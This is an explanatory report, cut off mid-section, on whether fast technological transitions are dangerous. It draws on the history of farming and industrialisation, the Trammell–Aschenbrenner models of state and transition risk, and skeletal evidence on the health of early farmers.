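# Is Rapid Technological Change Dangerous? What Past Transitions Show About the Risks of Speed

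## What counts as a fast transition, and how fast were the ones we know?

A technological transition is a change in technology large enough to alter how most people in a society live or work. The two largest are the shift from foraging to farming, which began in southwest Asia more than ten thousand years ago, and industrialisation, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Electricity and computing brought later transitions. The question here is whether the speed of a transition is dangerous in itself, apart from how much it changes and whether people end up better or worse off.

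Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argued that if AI came to replace human labour in most domains, the closest historical parallels would be the farming and industrial revolutions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, pointed out that two centuries of new machinery have not produced ever-rising unemployment, and concluded that history should make us wary of extreme predictions. Kishtainy also described the hand-loom weavers of Manchester, who worked 18-hour days for collapsing wages after the power loom took over their trade. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, wrote that societies had mostly adjusted in the past, but that "none of these successes were foreordained". They argued that Britain's industrial revolution could easily have failed without a Parliament able to rearrange property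 rights.

People who argue about the dangers of rapid change usually treat speed and scale together. The power loom may have ruined hand-loom weavers because it was adopted too quickly, but it might have ruined them at any pace.

### Speed, size and direction

The speed of a change is how much changes per unit of time. Suppose a tenant's rent will rise by £300 a month. The size of the change is £300 and its direction is upward. Its speed depends on whether the landlord adds it all next month or in small steps over ten years. The slower rise gives the tenant time to find better-paid work or a cheaper flat, and to that extent the harm of a sudden rise comes from its speed. But after ten years the rent is £300 higher either way, and if the tenant has found neither, the slower rise has only delayed the hardship.

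Whether a transition counts as fast also depends on what it is compared with. A change that takes fifty years may seem slow in calendar terms, but it is fast relative to a human lifetime, because people who trained for the old way of working have to earn a living in the new one. Speed can also be judged against the time institutions need to respond. If a legislature takes twenty years to pass and enforce a factory law, the law will come too late for a ten-year boom in mill-building but early in one that lasts a century.

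The harms a transition can cause differ greatly in severity. Disruption is harm to the people living through the transition, such as lost income, illness, early death or unrest, from which the society later recovers. Lock-in occurs when an arrangement or value, once settled, stays very hard to change for generations, even if it hurts no one at first. Catastrophe means mass death or social collapse, and an existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A society's record of recovering from disruption is weak evidence that it will avoid lock-in or catastrophe, since a country can recover from every slump and still be living with a bad settlement it made during one.

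Speed is to blame for one of these harms only if the harm would have been smaller had the same change been spread over a longer time. For example, if power looms had spread over sixty years instead of thirty, the hand weavers' craft would still have disappeared, but older weavers might have finished their careers while their children learned other trades. The slower version of history can't be observed, so the evidence has to come from places, trades or periods in which a similar change happened at different speeds. Comparing them requires some idea of what those speeds were.

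### Farming

Farming developed slowly even where it began. Wild wheat and barley scatter their grain when it ripens, whereas domesticated plants keep it until they are threshed. Archaeologists can tell them apart by the scar left where the ear broke up, which is smooth in wild barley and rough in domesticated barley. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) examined cereal remains from two sites in southern Jordan in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*. Around 9000 BCE, people there were gathering and managing barley and emmer wheat that still had the wild form. By 7500–7000 BCE, both crops were domesticated at one of the sites. Across the Fertile Crescent, plants that kept their grain became dominant only between about 7500 and 6300 BCE, 2,200 to 3,400 years after the start of the period that produced the first enlarged grains, around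 9700 BCE. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* gives a longer span for wheat and barley, 3,000 to 4,000 years.

Not all archaeobotanists accept such figures. *When half is more than the whole*, a study of wheat domestication, warns against inferring the length of the process directly from the changing proportions of wild and domestic ears. The starting date is also uncertain. Researchers had taken large grains as a sign that people were tilling the soil, but Whitlam's team found that barley grains grew larger where the plants had more water, and found no sign of regular tillage. Water explained only about a quarter of the variation in grain size at the better-documented site. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for domestication to count as fast. Even if it took only a third as long as the longer estimates suggest, it lasted some thirty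 generations or more.

The spread of farming into Europe was hardly quicker. In *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005) plotted the radiocarbon ages of 735 early farming sites in Europe and the Near East against their distance from the places where farming probably started. From the slope, they estimated that farming spread at between 0.6 and 1.3 kilometres a year. At that rate it took more than 3,000 years, or about a hundred generations, to reach north-west Europe.

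Pinhasi and colleagues also worked out how fast farming should have moved if farmers simply had children and some of those children settled a little further on. In their model the speed of the frontier is

v = √(am/T) / (1 + aT/2)

where *a* is the growth rate of a farming population on new land, *m* the average squared distance that people move in a generation, and *T* the length of a generation. The denominator slows the frontier down because children stay with their parents until they are grown. Anthropological records suggest growth of about 3 per cent a year, mobility of 900 to 2,200 square kilometres and a generation of 29 to 35 years. Those values give 0.6 to 1.1 kilometres a year, close to the observed range. Births and short moves are therefore enough to account for the pace.

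That match does not prove that farming spread through migration. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated the expansion and found that you can tell very little from the speed of the frontier about how often foragers copied their farming neighbours. They base their own case for migration on ancient DNA. To match the ancestry of 618 early Europeans, they had to assume that fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager to farming in a year.

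An average over a continent can also hide fast local change. Farming took a hundred generations to spread across Europe, but its arrival could be sudden for the people in its way. According to *Time delayed processes in physics, biophysics and archaeology* (2007), farming moved at 4 to 6 kilometres a year along the Danube and the Rhine and at about 10 along the Mediterranean. In other places it stalled. Farmers had reached Cyprus by about 8200 BCE, yet farming took almost another thousand years to appear on Crete, although people in the region already used boats. At the average pace, the farming frontier would have crossed a foraging band's thirty-kilometre territory in about one generation. At the Mediterranean pace, it would have taken about three years.

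### The growth of the world economy

A common way to compare farming and industry on one scale is to estimate total world output and see how long it took to double. The economist Robin Hanson did this for the last two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), treating history as a succession of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. His preferred version has three modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, every 909 years once farming became dominant in about 4900 BCE, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. Each new mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

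The last figure needs care, since the world economy has never sustained growth that fast. Hanson joined an old mode *x* to a new mode *y* with the formula

C(x, y, a) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

in which a large value of *a* makes the switch nearly instant and a value close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit gave 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. So in this model farming replaced hunting rather sharply, by the standards of a mode that lasted millennia, whereas industry has been blending into the older economy for centuries and was due to overtake it only around 2020. The 6.3 years is a rate that the model expects the world to approach. The actual doubling time is nearer twenty: Open Philanthropy put world output in 2019 at twice its level in 2000. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four modes, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and it matched the data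 almost as well.

For the era before 10,000 BCE, Hanson had only two population estimates, one of them inferred from genetic evidence. From then until modern times, his series rests mainly on a historical atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Many of its numbers are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population's size from their view of how its economy was doing, so using their figures to measure the economy is circular. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the evidence on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

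Poor data make it hard to settle whether growth came in jumps at all. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a modeller with a rival account described a single equation for the whole of history, g = s·yᴮ, where *g* is the growth rate and *y* is the size of the economy. If B is zero, the economy grows at a steady rate, and if B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. The best estimate of B since 10,000 BCE was about 0.55, which means continuous acceleration without separate modes. But when the modeller fitted the equation only to data up to 1700, it gave a probability of roughly one in ten to output as high as that of 1820, which is a faint hint of a jump. The modeller accepted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may not beat informal argument.

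The difference affects how dangerous speed is, because a jump would catch institutions unprepared in a way that a long acceleration might not. Rough magnitudes are enough here. Hanson estimates that world output grew by about 5 per cent over seventy years of the farming era. Most of that growth came from a larger population, and output per person changed little. The doubling times in *Hyperbolic growth*, which come from similar estimates, imply that a person born in 1900 saw world output rise about eightfold by 1975.

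### Britain during industrialisation

World totals are a poor guide to any one country, and Britain matters most for industrialisation. Deane and Cole's *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* (1962) was the standard account for about twenty years. It found a marked acceleration in the last two decades of the eighteenth century that continued into the nineteenth, but no break in the 1760s and 1770s, where older histories had placed one. On its figures, income per head grew by about 1.6 per cent a year between 1801 and 1831, a rate that would triple it in seventy years.

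In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley cut these numbers heavily. Crafts (2019) explained in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* that Deane and Cole had adjusted incomes for inflation with an unsuitable price index. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* gives Crafts's revised growth rates as 0.31 per cent a year for 1700–60 and 0.35 per cent for 1780–1801. For the first three decades of the nineteenth century, the revised rate was about 0.5 per cent, a third of the earlier figure. Estimates of total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, fell even further. For 1801–30, accounts based on Deane and Cole had put it at 1.3 per cent a year, and Crafts now puts it at 0.19.

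Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later rebuilt the national accounts as far back as 1270 from farm records, customs ledgers and similar sources. Their work broadly confirmed the slow version. Newer estimates put growth per head at around half a per cent a year from 1700 to 1870, and about 1.2 per cent after 1830. Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, noted that income per head grew slightly more slowly after 1800 than it had after the Black Death, but that population was now also rising fast and years of shrinking income had become fewer and milder. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, found no upward trend in income per person before the 1660s and two distinct accelerations afterwards, one of them before the industrial revolution.

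Growth was slow in this age of famous inventions because new methods at first transformed only a small part of the economy. Steam power was the general-purpose technology of the time, meaning one used across most of the economy, and Crafts estimates that it added 0.014 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. Vickers and Ziebarth stressed that such a technology needs further investment before it raises productivity much. Steam power required high-pressure engines, and electricity required factory owners to rearrange their shop floors.

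As with the foragers, the national average can change slowly while one trade or town changes very fast. Income per head measures how quickly the country grew richer, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the skills of particular people, such as the weavers, lost their value. Wages and death rates, covered in the section on industrialisation, are better guides.

### Faster followers

Countries that industrialised later could copy earlier ones, and they grew much faster. South Korean income per head rose roughly tenfold between 1960 and the mid-1990s, or 6 to 7 per cent a year. At the rate Britain managed after 1830, the same rise would take about 190 years. In China, official figures show income per head growing by about 8.5 per cent a year in the four decades after the 1978 reforms, a more than twentyfold increase. Some economists think the official figures overstate growth, but no plausible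 correction brings it close to the British rate.

Individual technologies have also spread faster over time. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. The lag averaged 45 years and was shorter for newer technologies. After a technology arrives, decades may pass before most people use it or before it raises output. This delay also seems to have shrunk. Kishtainy compared computing with steam and called the speed and size of computing's productivity gains historically unprecedented. Kishtainy also expected AI to have an effect faster than earlier general-purpose technologies had.

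The table compares these speeds. A lifetime here means seventy years, and the British rows are calculated on the assumption that the growth rate lasted that long.

| Change | Measured speed | Within one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication of cereals, southwest Asia | 2,000 to 4,000 years | About 2 to 3.5 per cent of the process |
| Spread of farming across Europe | 0.6 to 1.3 km a year | The frontier advances 40 to 90 km |
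| World output in Hanson's farming mode | Doubles every 909 years | Up 5 per cent |
| World output, 1900–75 | Doubles in 40, then 20, then 15 years | Up about eightfold |
| British income per head, 1801–31, older estimate | 1.6 per cent a year | Up threefold |
| British income per head, 1801–31, revised | 0.5 per cent a year | Up about 40 per cent |
| British income per head, 1830–70 | 1.2 per cent a year | Up 2.3 times |
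| South Korean income per head, 1960 to mid-1990s | 6 to 7 per cent a year | Up about tenfold in half a lifetime |
| Chinese income per head, 1978–2018, official figures | About 8.5 per cent a year | Up more than twentyfold in 40 years |
| Arrival of a new technology in a country, 1820–2003 | 45 years after invention, on average | Usually arrives |

The rows can't be compared directly because they use different measures, such as kilometres of frontier and percentages of income. Even so, the two largest transitions, farming and industrialization, were slow where they began. Nobody in Jordan in 9000 BCE could have noticed that barley was becoming a crop, and average incomes rose so slowly during the life of a Briton born in 1760 that a bad harvest could hide the gains. If either transition did harm where it began, it is doubtful that speed was the cause, at least when measured across the whole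 society.

Evidence about speed has to come mainly from places where a similar change happened faster: territories that farmers or industrial powers entered from outside, countries that industrialised in a generation, and trades and towns that changed abruptly while the country as a whole changed slowly. Britain can then serve as the slower case to compare with South Korea or China, but the comparison is imperfect because later industrialisers differed from Britain in more than pace. They could import vaccines and sewers along with factories, and in some of them a conqueror or a planning ministry set the pace. These differences may partly explain why a country that industrialised quickly suffered more or less than Britain did.

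## How could speed itself make a change more or less dangerous?

A faster change gives people less time to prepare for each new danger, but they also spend less time exposed to it. Which effect is stronger depends on where the danger comes from, and economists have built models to work out how.

The most detailed analysis is *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which examines whether faster technological progress makes humanity more likely to eventually destroy itself. The paper is about existential catastrophe, which can happen only once, but the same arithmetic works for recurring harms, such as riots or epidemics, if we calculate the expected number of them instead of the probability of a single one.

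### Adding up risk over time

The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over time:

X = ∫ δ(t) dt

The probability of survival is then e^(−X), where e is about 2.718. For example, a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year for a century gives X = 0.1 and a 90.5 per cent chance of survival. If the same hazard lasts a thousand years, X rises to 1 and the chance of survival falls to 37 per cent. After ten thousand years it is about one in 20,000.

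Any constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually. A civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if its hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough to keep X, the total hazard added up over all time, finite. A rate that halves every time the elapsed time doubles falls too slowly.

### When the danger comes from the level of technology

State risk is the risk of remaining at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are the obvious example, because each year they exist is another chance for someone to use them. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that the hazard rate depends only on A.

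Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add up the risk across levels of technology instead of across years. The time a society spends on a small step dA is the size of the step divided by the speed *v* at which technology is advancing, so

X = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA

A society that moves twice as fast through a dangerous range of technology spends half as long there and so runs half the risk. In the online discussion of an early draft (2019) of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader compared this to crossing a fixed distance in the rain, where someone who runs is out in it for less time.

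In this model, acceleration doesn't make people less safe in the long run, because they were going to pass through the same levels of technology anyway. People living through it might well think otherwise, since if more advanced technology is more dangerous, moving faster brings the higher hazard sooner and raises the annual risk. At worst, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, which happens when X is infinite and catastrophe is certain either way. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite X finite.

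Technological stagnation, by contrast, is eventually fatal because the hazard rate never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 state. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

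All of this depends on the assumption that a given level of technology is equally dangerous however quickly a society reached it. Under that assumption, a country that has had fifty years to get used to a weapon faces the same annual hazard as one that has had five. If experience makes people safer, slower change has an advantage that the formula leaves out.

### When the danger comes from the change itself

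Transition risk comes from introducing a new technology, not from living with it. An experiment in a virology laboratory may go wrong on the day, and if it doesn't, the danger has passed. To include such risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on speed as well:

δ = c · A^α · v^ζ

Here *c* is a constant, α sets how the danger changes with the level of technology, and ζ (zeta) sets how it changes with the speed of development. Adding up across levels of technology gives

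X = ∫ c · A^α · v^(ζ−1) dA

The −1 in the exponent reflects the benefit of shorter exposure. As development speeds up, cumulative risk falls if ζ is below 1, stays the same if ζ is exactly 1, and rises if ζ is above 1.

Suppose a society has ten units of technology to develop, *c* is 0.001, and α is zero, so that no unit is riskier than another. At speed 1, the work takes ten years with a hazard rate of 0.001 a year, and cumulative risk is 0.010 whatever the value of ζ. At speed 2, the work takes five years, and cumulative risk depends on ζ.

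| ζ | Hazard rate at speed 2 | Cumulative risk at speed 1 | Cumulative risk at speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 a year | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.002 a year | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.004 a year | 0.010 | 0.020 |

When ζ is 1, the risk of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way. In the rain comparison, this is like raindrops hanging motionless in the air, so a runner hits as many of them as a walker. ζ exceeds 1 only if experiments are more dangerous when done at the same time than when done one after another.

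Rapid change can be more dangerous because new developments may arrive close together and interact. A method for making a virus spread more easily and a cheap kit for assembling viruses at home might each be manageable alone, but not if both arrive before anyone has dealt with either. Developments that arrive together can also overwhelm a safeguard they share. A team of inspectors that can check twenty laboratories properly may miss a great deal if it has to check two hundred.

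The same thing can happen with ordinary economic harm. Suppose a thousand weavers will lose their trade in a town where other employers can take on a hundred of them a year. If the losses are spread over ten years, nobody is out of work for long. If they come within two years, 800 people are still out of work at the end of the second year. The extra unemployment is due to speed alone. This example also shows that a single exponent may be too simple, because speed does no harm here until the losses exceed a hundred a year, and then it does a lot.

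### Urns and roulette

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated transition risk by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because we can't un-invent a technology.

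If every draw from the urn has the same chance of producing a black ball, drawing faster brings the disaster sooner but doesn't make it more likely to happen eventually. For this reason, a reader of Aschenbrenner's draft took the urn to mean that growth is neutral.

The economist Charles Jones built the same idea into what he called a "Russian roulette" model of growth in 2016. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) returned to the trade-off between growth and existential risk, this time for AI. In the notation above, both models have ζ = 1 and α = −1, so each 1 per cent improvement in technology carries the same risk, whether it takes a month or a decade. People may reach a point where they should stop, because they are already rich and another improvement isn't worth the risk. But how fast they get there doesn't affect the cumulative risk.

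Timing matters more in Bostrom's full argument than the urn alone suggests. A black ball is deadly only by default, in a world with limited policing, limited global governance and at least a few people who would cause mass destruction if they could. A world that had changed those conditions first might survive it. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The period of vulnerability would begin with that discovery and end if someone found an affordable protection. In some such cases, Bostrom argues, worldwide surveillance would have to be in place before the invention. A ball that would be fatal in one decade could therefore be survivable in a later one, and the speed of drawing would matter a great deal if protection didn't speed up too.

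### When safety keeps to its own calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this goes as badly as possible. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by an index *x*, which represents the policies and tools that keep people safe. The index falls as safety improves, and it follows the calendar whatever happens to technology:

δ = A · x, where x = (1 + t)^(−2) and A = (1 + t)^k

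A larger *k* means faster technological growth. The hazard rate is (1 + t)^(k−2), and as long as *k* is below 1, cumulative risk, X, is 1/(1 − k). When *k* is 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. When *k* is 0.75, X is 4 and the chance is under 2 per cent. If *k* is 1 or more, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

The safest choice in this example is not to advance at all, which gives X = 1 and a 37 per cent chance of survival. Standing still was fatal with state risk alone, but here safety keeps improving during the standstill, so the risk falls while society waits.

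Some real safeguards probably do develop at their own pace, however fast the technology changes. Training a profession of inspectors takes years, and so does building trust between rival governments. But other safeguards can develop faster when the need is greater or more money is available. The measured response times later in this report show how much societies have sped up their defences.

### Why wealth might make speed safer

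Trammell and Aschenbrenner doubt that safety usually follows a fixed calendar, because richer people are willing to pay more for it. In their main model, a society could consume everything it is able to produce, A, but chooses to consume only a fraction *x* and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = c · A^α · x^β

with β greater than α, and α greater than zero. Technology still makes the world more dangerous if policy doesn't change. But a society that held its consumption steady and put all further growth into safety could bring the hazard rate down.

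A hypothetical planner, who may be fairly impatient, chooses *x* at every moment, weighing consumption now against the chance of losing the future. While the society is poor, extra consumption is worth a great deal, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate climbs. Later, people have most of what they want and more to lose, so the planner gives up more and more consumption to keep them alive, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

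Whether it falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In this model, survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

Faster growth helps in two ways. The society spends less time at each level of technology, as before, and the prospect of a richer future gives the planner more reason to protect that future today.

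To illustrate the size of the effect, they simulated a world that starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Growth is 2 per cent a year, and the hazard rate has now reached 0.1 per cent a year and will peak in about 25 years. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is 65 per cent. They then simulated what would happen if technology jumped ten years ahead overnight. Skipping that decade removes 0.011 of cumulative risk, which raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

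That is a small gain for such a large jump. On the same numbers, a ten-year standstill followed by normal growth would add 0.010 to cumulative risk and lower the chance of survival by about 0.6 percentage points. Cumulative risk from today onwards is about 0.43, so people would offset this loss if they used the standstill to cut all later risk by a little over 2 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of the parameters for illustration, so these figures aren't reliable estimates of the real chance of survival. They do suggest that, in this model, a fairly small improvement in safety would outweigh the benefit of speed.

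Good policy can also make transition risk less sensitive to speed. Once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, a brief acceleration raises cumulative risk only if ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the simulation. But the simulated planner doesn't begin making this sacrifice for another 25 years, and until then the threshold is still 1.

The higher threshold also depends on safety measures that cover many risks at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory in a region, however many there are, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the model "in no sense a thorough study" of how growth affects transition risk.

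### Stopping is different from slowing down

A society that slows down still reaches every level of technology eventually, while one that stops avoids the dangers of the levels it never reaches. In the example of ten units with ζ = 1, slowing down leaves cumulative risk at 0.010, while stopping after five units reduces it to 0.005. If all risk came from new technology, a complete halt would always be safest.

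But a society that stops inventing also keeps the dangers it already has. Suppose that existing weapons add a hazard of 0.0001 a year, which later inventions would have removed. Over fifty years this adds up to 0.005, the same amount of risk the society avoided by stopping. After that, its total risk is higher than if it had continued.

With both kinds of risk present, the safest speed can lie somewhere in between. Let existing technology add a constant hazard *s* per year while society develops the ten units, and let ζ be 2. Cumulative risk over that period is

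X = 10 · (s/v + c · v)

which is lowest when *v* is the square root of *s*/*c*. If *s* and *c* are both 0.001, the best speed is 1 and X is 0.020. Either doubling or halving that speed raises X to 0.025.

In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". They add, in a passage reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rate increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

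The safest rate of progress can be positive but still very low. In the formula above, if *s* is a hundredth of *c*, the best speed is 0.1. The result therefore doesn't support the interpretation in 2PM, a business newsletter, that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". Whether the current pace is above or below the safest one depends on how much danger comes from technology we already have.

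Readers of Aschenbrenner's draft disagreed about this. One started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 19 per cent chance of a human-made existential catastrophe within a hundred years. This reader thought that stopping growth now would cut the chance to between 0.3 and 4 per cent, because most of the danger lies in technologies that don't exist yet. Another reader replied that today's hazard was perhaps 1 per cent a century, mainly from existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate, and guessed that stopping growth would lower it only to 0.8 per cent.

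The two estimates are compatible, because the reply was about the current hazard and Ord's figure includes dangers that have yet to arrive. At 0.8 per cent a century, a world that halted technological progress would take about 2,600 years to accumulate the risk Ord expects in a single century, though it would still be doomed eventually. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argued that stagnation might be better than climbing a "risk mountain" if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Someone who cares mostly about the next few thousand years can accept this more easily than someone who wants humanity to last indefinitely.

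### Would real governments behave like the planner?

In slides for an economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) set out three things someone would have to believe to favour faster AI development on safety grounds. The first is that AI would speed up the development of all kinds of technology. The second is that the hazard comes mainly from the state of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of development. The third is that policymakers would balance consumption and safety well.

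The belief that policymakers already spend sensibly on safety is hard to defend. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on special concern for the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley's estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade, about 0.06 per cent of world consumption, would cut the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 per cent to 1.75 per cent or less. If the estimate is even roughly right, governments are passing up cheap safety that a sensible planner would buy.

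Part of the reason is that no single planner exists. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a blog post on possible extensions of the model, points out that reducing existential risk is a global public good. A country that reduces the risk bears the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so countries spend too little on it. Rivalry can make this worse, because governments may take risks for fear of falling behind. A later section describes the bargaining model of war, which helps explain this danger.

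Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can shrink or reverse the benefit of speed. But they argue that speed also makes societies rich, and therefore careful, sooner, and that only a severe and lasting policy failure would outweigh this advantage. Their argument is fair if governments eventually spend their wealth on safety, but much weaker if the greatest danger comes before then.

The assumption that all technologies speed up together is also doubtful. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result covers only faster movement along the same path of development, and that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the pace of all technology. Even if their model is right, a subsidy could increase risk by bringing a dangerous technology forward without its safeguards.

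Some kinds of work are also easier to speed up than others. *Deep Dive 3* discusses the argument that AI development divides among many teams more easily than safety research does. If so, extra money and people would widen the gap between development and safety. But the post's author doubts that rapid progress is dangerous in itself, and sees no reason to think that risk would rise if spending on AI grew tenfold and 80 per cent of the increase went to safety work, such as checking that new systems behaved correctly.

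The models alone therefore can't show whether speed is dangerous. The most useful facts about past transitions would be whether harms interacted, so that several changes at once did more damage than the same changes one after another, and whether safeguards kept pace with the dangers they were meant to contain. For the hand weavers, that means finding out how quickly other work appeared as power looms spread. For a growing industrial town, it means finding out whether clean water and sewers came sooner when the population rose faster, or took just as long while more people fell ill.

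## Did the spread of farming harm the people who lived through it?

Farming is the clearest case of a transition that was very large and, where it began, very slow. If early farmers were worse off than the foragers before them, then a large change can do harm even when it is slow. The foragers whose land the farmers moved into are a separate case, because for them the change could come within a lifetime.

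People in several parts of the world began farming independently. In China they domesticated millet between about 8300 and 6700 BCE and rice later, and in sub-Saharan Africa they domesticated sorghum, pearl millet and African rice. Farming spread from such centres partly by copying, as when foragers in central Anatolia took it up, and partly by migration, which predominated in Europe. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023) stressed how much the pace varied in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*. In the Levant and China, people mixed foraging with farming for thousands of years, whereas in the Nile Valley farming arrived from outside as a nearly complete package.

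### The health of early farmers

In 1984 the anthropologists Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos published *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a collection of studies comparing skeletons from before and after people adopted farming. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a 2021 review, this early work linked farming in many places to shorter adults and more signs of bone disease. Later studies have mostly agreed. The usual explanation is that farmers ate a narrower range of foods, went hungry when crops failed and caught more infections in settled villages.

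Researchers commonly use three signs in skeletons as evidence of hardship in childhood. Bands of thin enamel form on the teeth when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth. Porous patches in the eye sockets or on top of the skull form when the bone marrow expands, often after infection or poor nutrition. The third sign is short adult height, since children who are underfed or often ill grow less.

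But height also depends on genes, and Europe's first farmers were largely migrants with different ancestry from the local foragers. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two influences in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*. They studied 167 prehistoric Europeans for whom they had both DNA and a height estimate from limb bones. They calculated a genetic score for each person from variants that affect height in modern Europeans, then checked who was taller or shorter than the score predicted.

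The 46 people from the Neolithic, the period of early farming, were on average 3.8 cm shorter than predicted compared with 23 earlier foragers. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4 per cent of the time. People then regained height relative to prediction, by 2.0 cm in the Copper Age, 2.7 cm by the Bronze Age and 3.3 cm by the Iron Age.

The genetic score explains only 8 per cent of the variation in height, so it can't remove all the effects of ancestry. When the team added broader measures of ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, and a gap that large would arise by chance 12 per cent of the time. Marciniak and colleagues think this version overcorrects, because it counts some genetic effects twice. But a larger study also suggests that the gap was small. *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans*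 (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, 2025) compared the thigh bones and DNA of 659 people and found that Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than the foragers before them, and that genes explained at least part of the difference. Some earlier studies, based on bones alone, had estimated a drop of around 10 cm, so the harm to growth was probably much smaller than archaeologists once believed.

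### The osteological paradox

Marks on skeletons are also hard to interpret, as James Wood and colleagues explained in the 1992 paper *The Osteological Paradox*. Suppose an infection strikes a hundred children in each of two villages. In the first, 40 die within days, before the illness can mark their skeletons. In the second, the children are stronger and all survive, but 40 grow up with damaged tooth enamel. An archaeologist who dug up both cemeteries would find more signs of illness in the second village, although its children had fared better.

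Cemeteries are also a biased sample of the living. *From Optimism to Opportunity*, a 2026 review, explains that frail people are more likely than their peers to die at any given age, so they are over-represented among the skeletons of that age. Researchers now often test whether people with a particular mark died younger than people without it. Population growth distorts the sample further, because a growing village has many children and therefore many child burials, even if each child's chance of survival hasn't changed.

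The same problem can affect comparisons of height. If sickly children died among foragers but survived among farmers, the average adult farmer would be shorter even though farming had saved lives. The marks are also not closely related to height. Among the skeletons that Marciniak's team could assess for all three marks, at least one mark appeared in 14 of 18 Neolithic people and in 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, when people had regained most of the lost height. Relative to their predicted heights, people with a mark were less than a centimetre shorter than people without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

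Averages may also hide harm to particular groups. *Environmental stress rather than genetics influenced height differences in early Neolithic people*, a press release from the publisher Springer Nature, reports that genes and diet alone can't explain the height difference between women and men in early Neolithic northern Europe. Cultural factors may have contributed. If some communities treated girls worse than boys, an average for everyone would understate the harm to girls.

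### Was a slower transition gentler?

Stock's team measured 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions, so we can compare slow transitions with faster ones. In the Levant and China, where people domesticated their own crops over a long period, height and body mass stayed stable. In some regions, people had become shorter before farming began, so farming can't have started the decline there.

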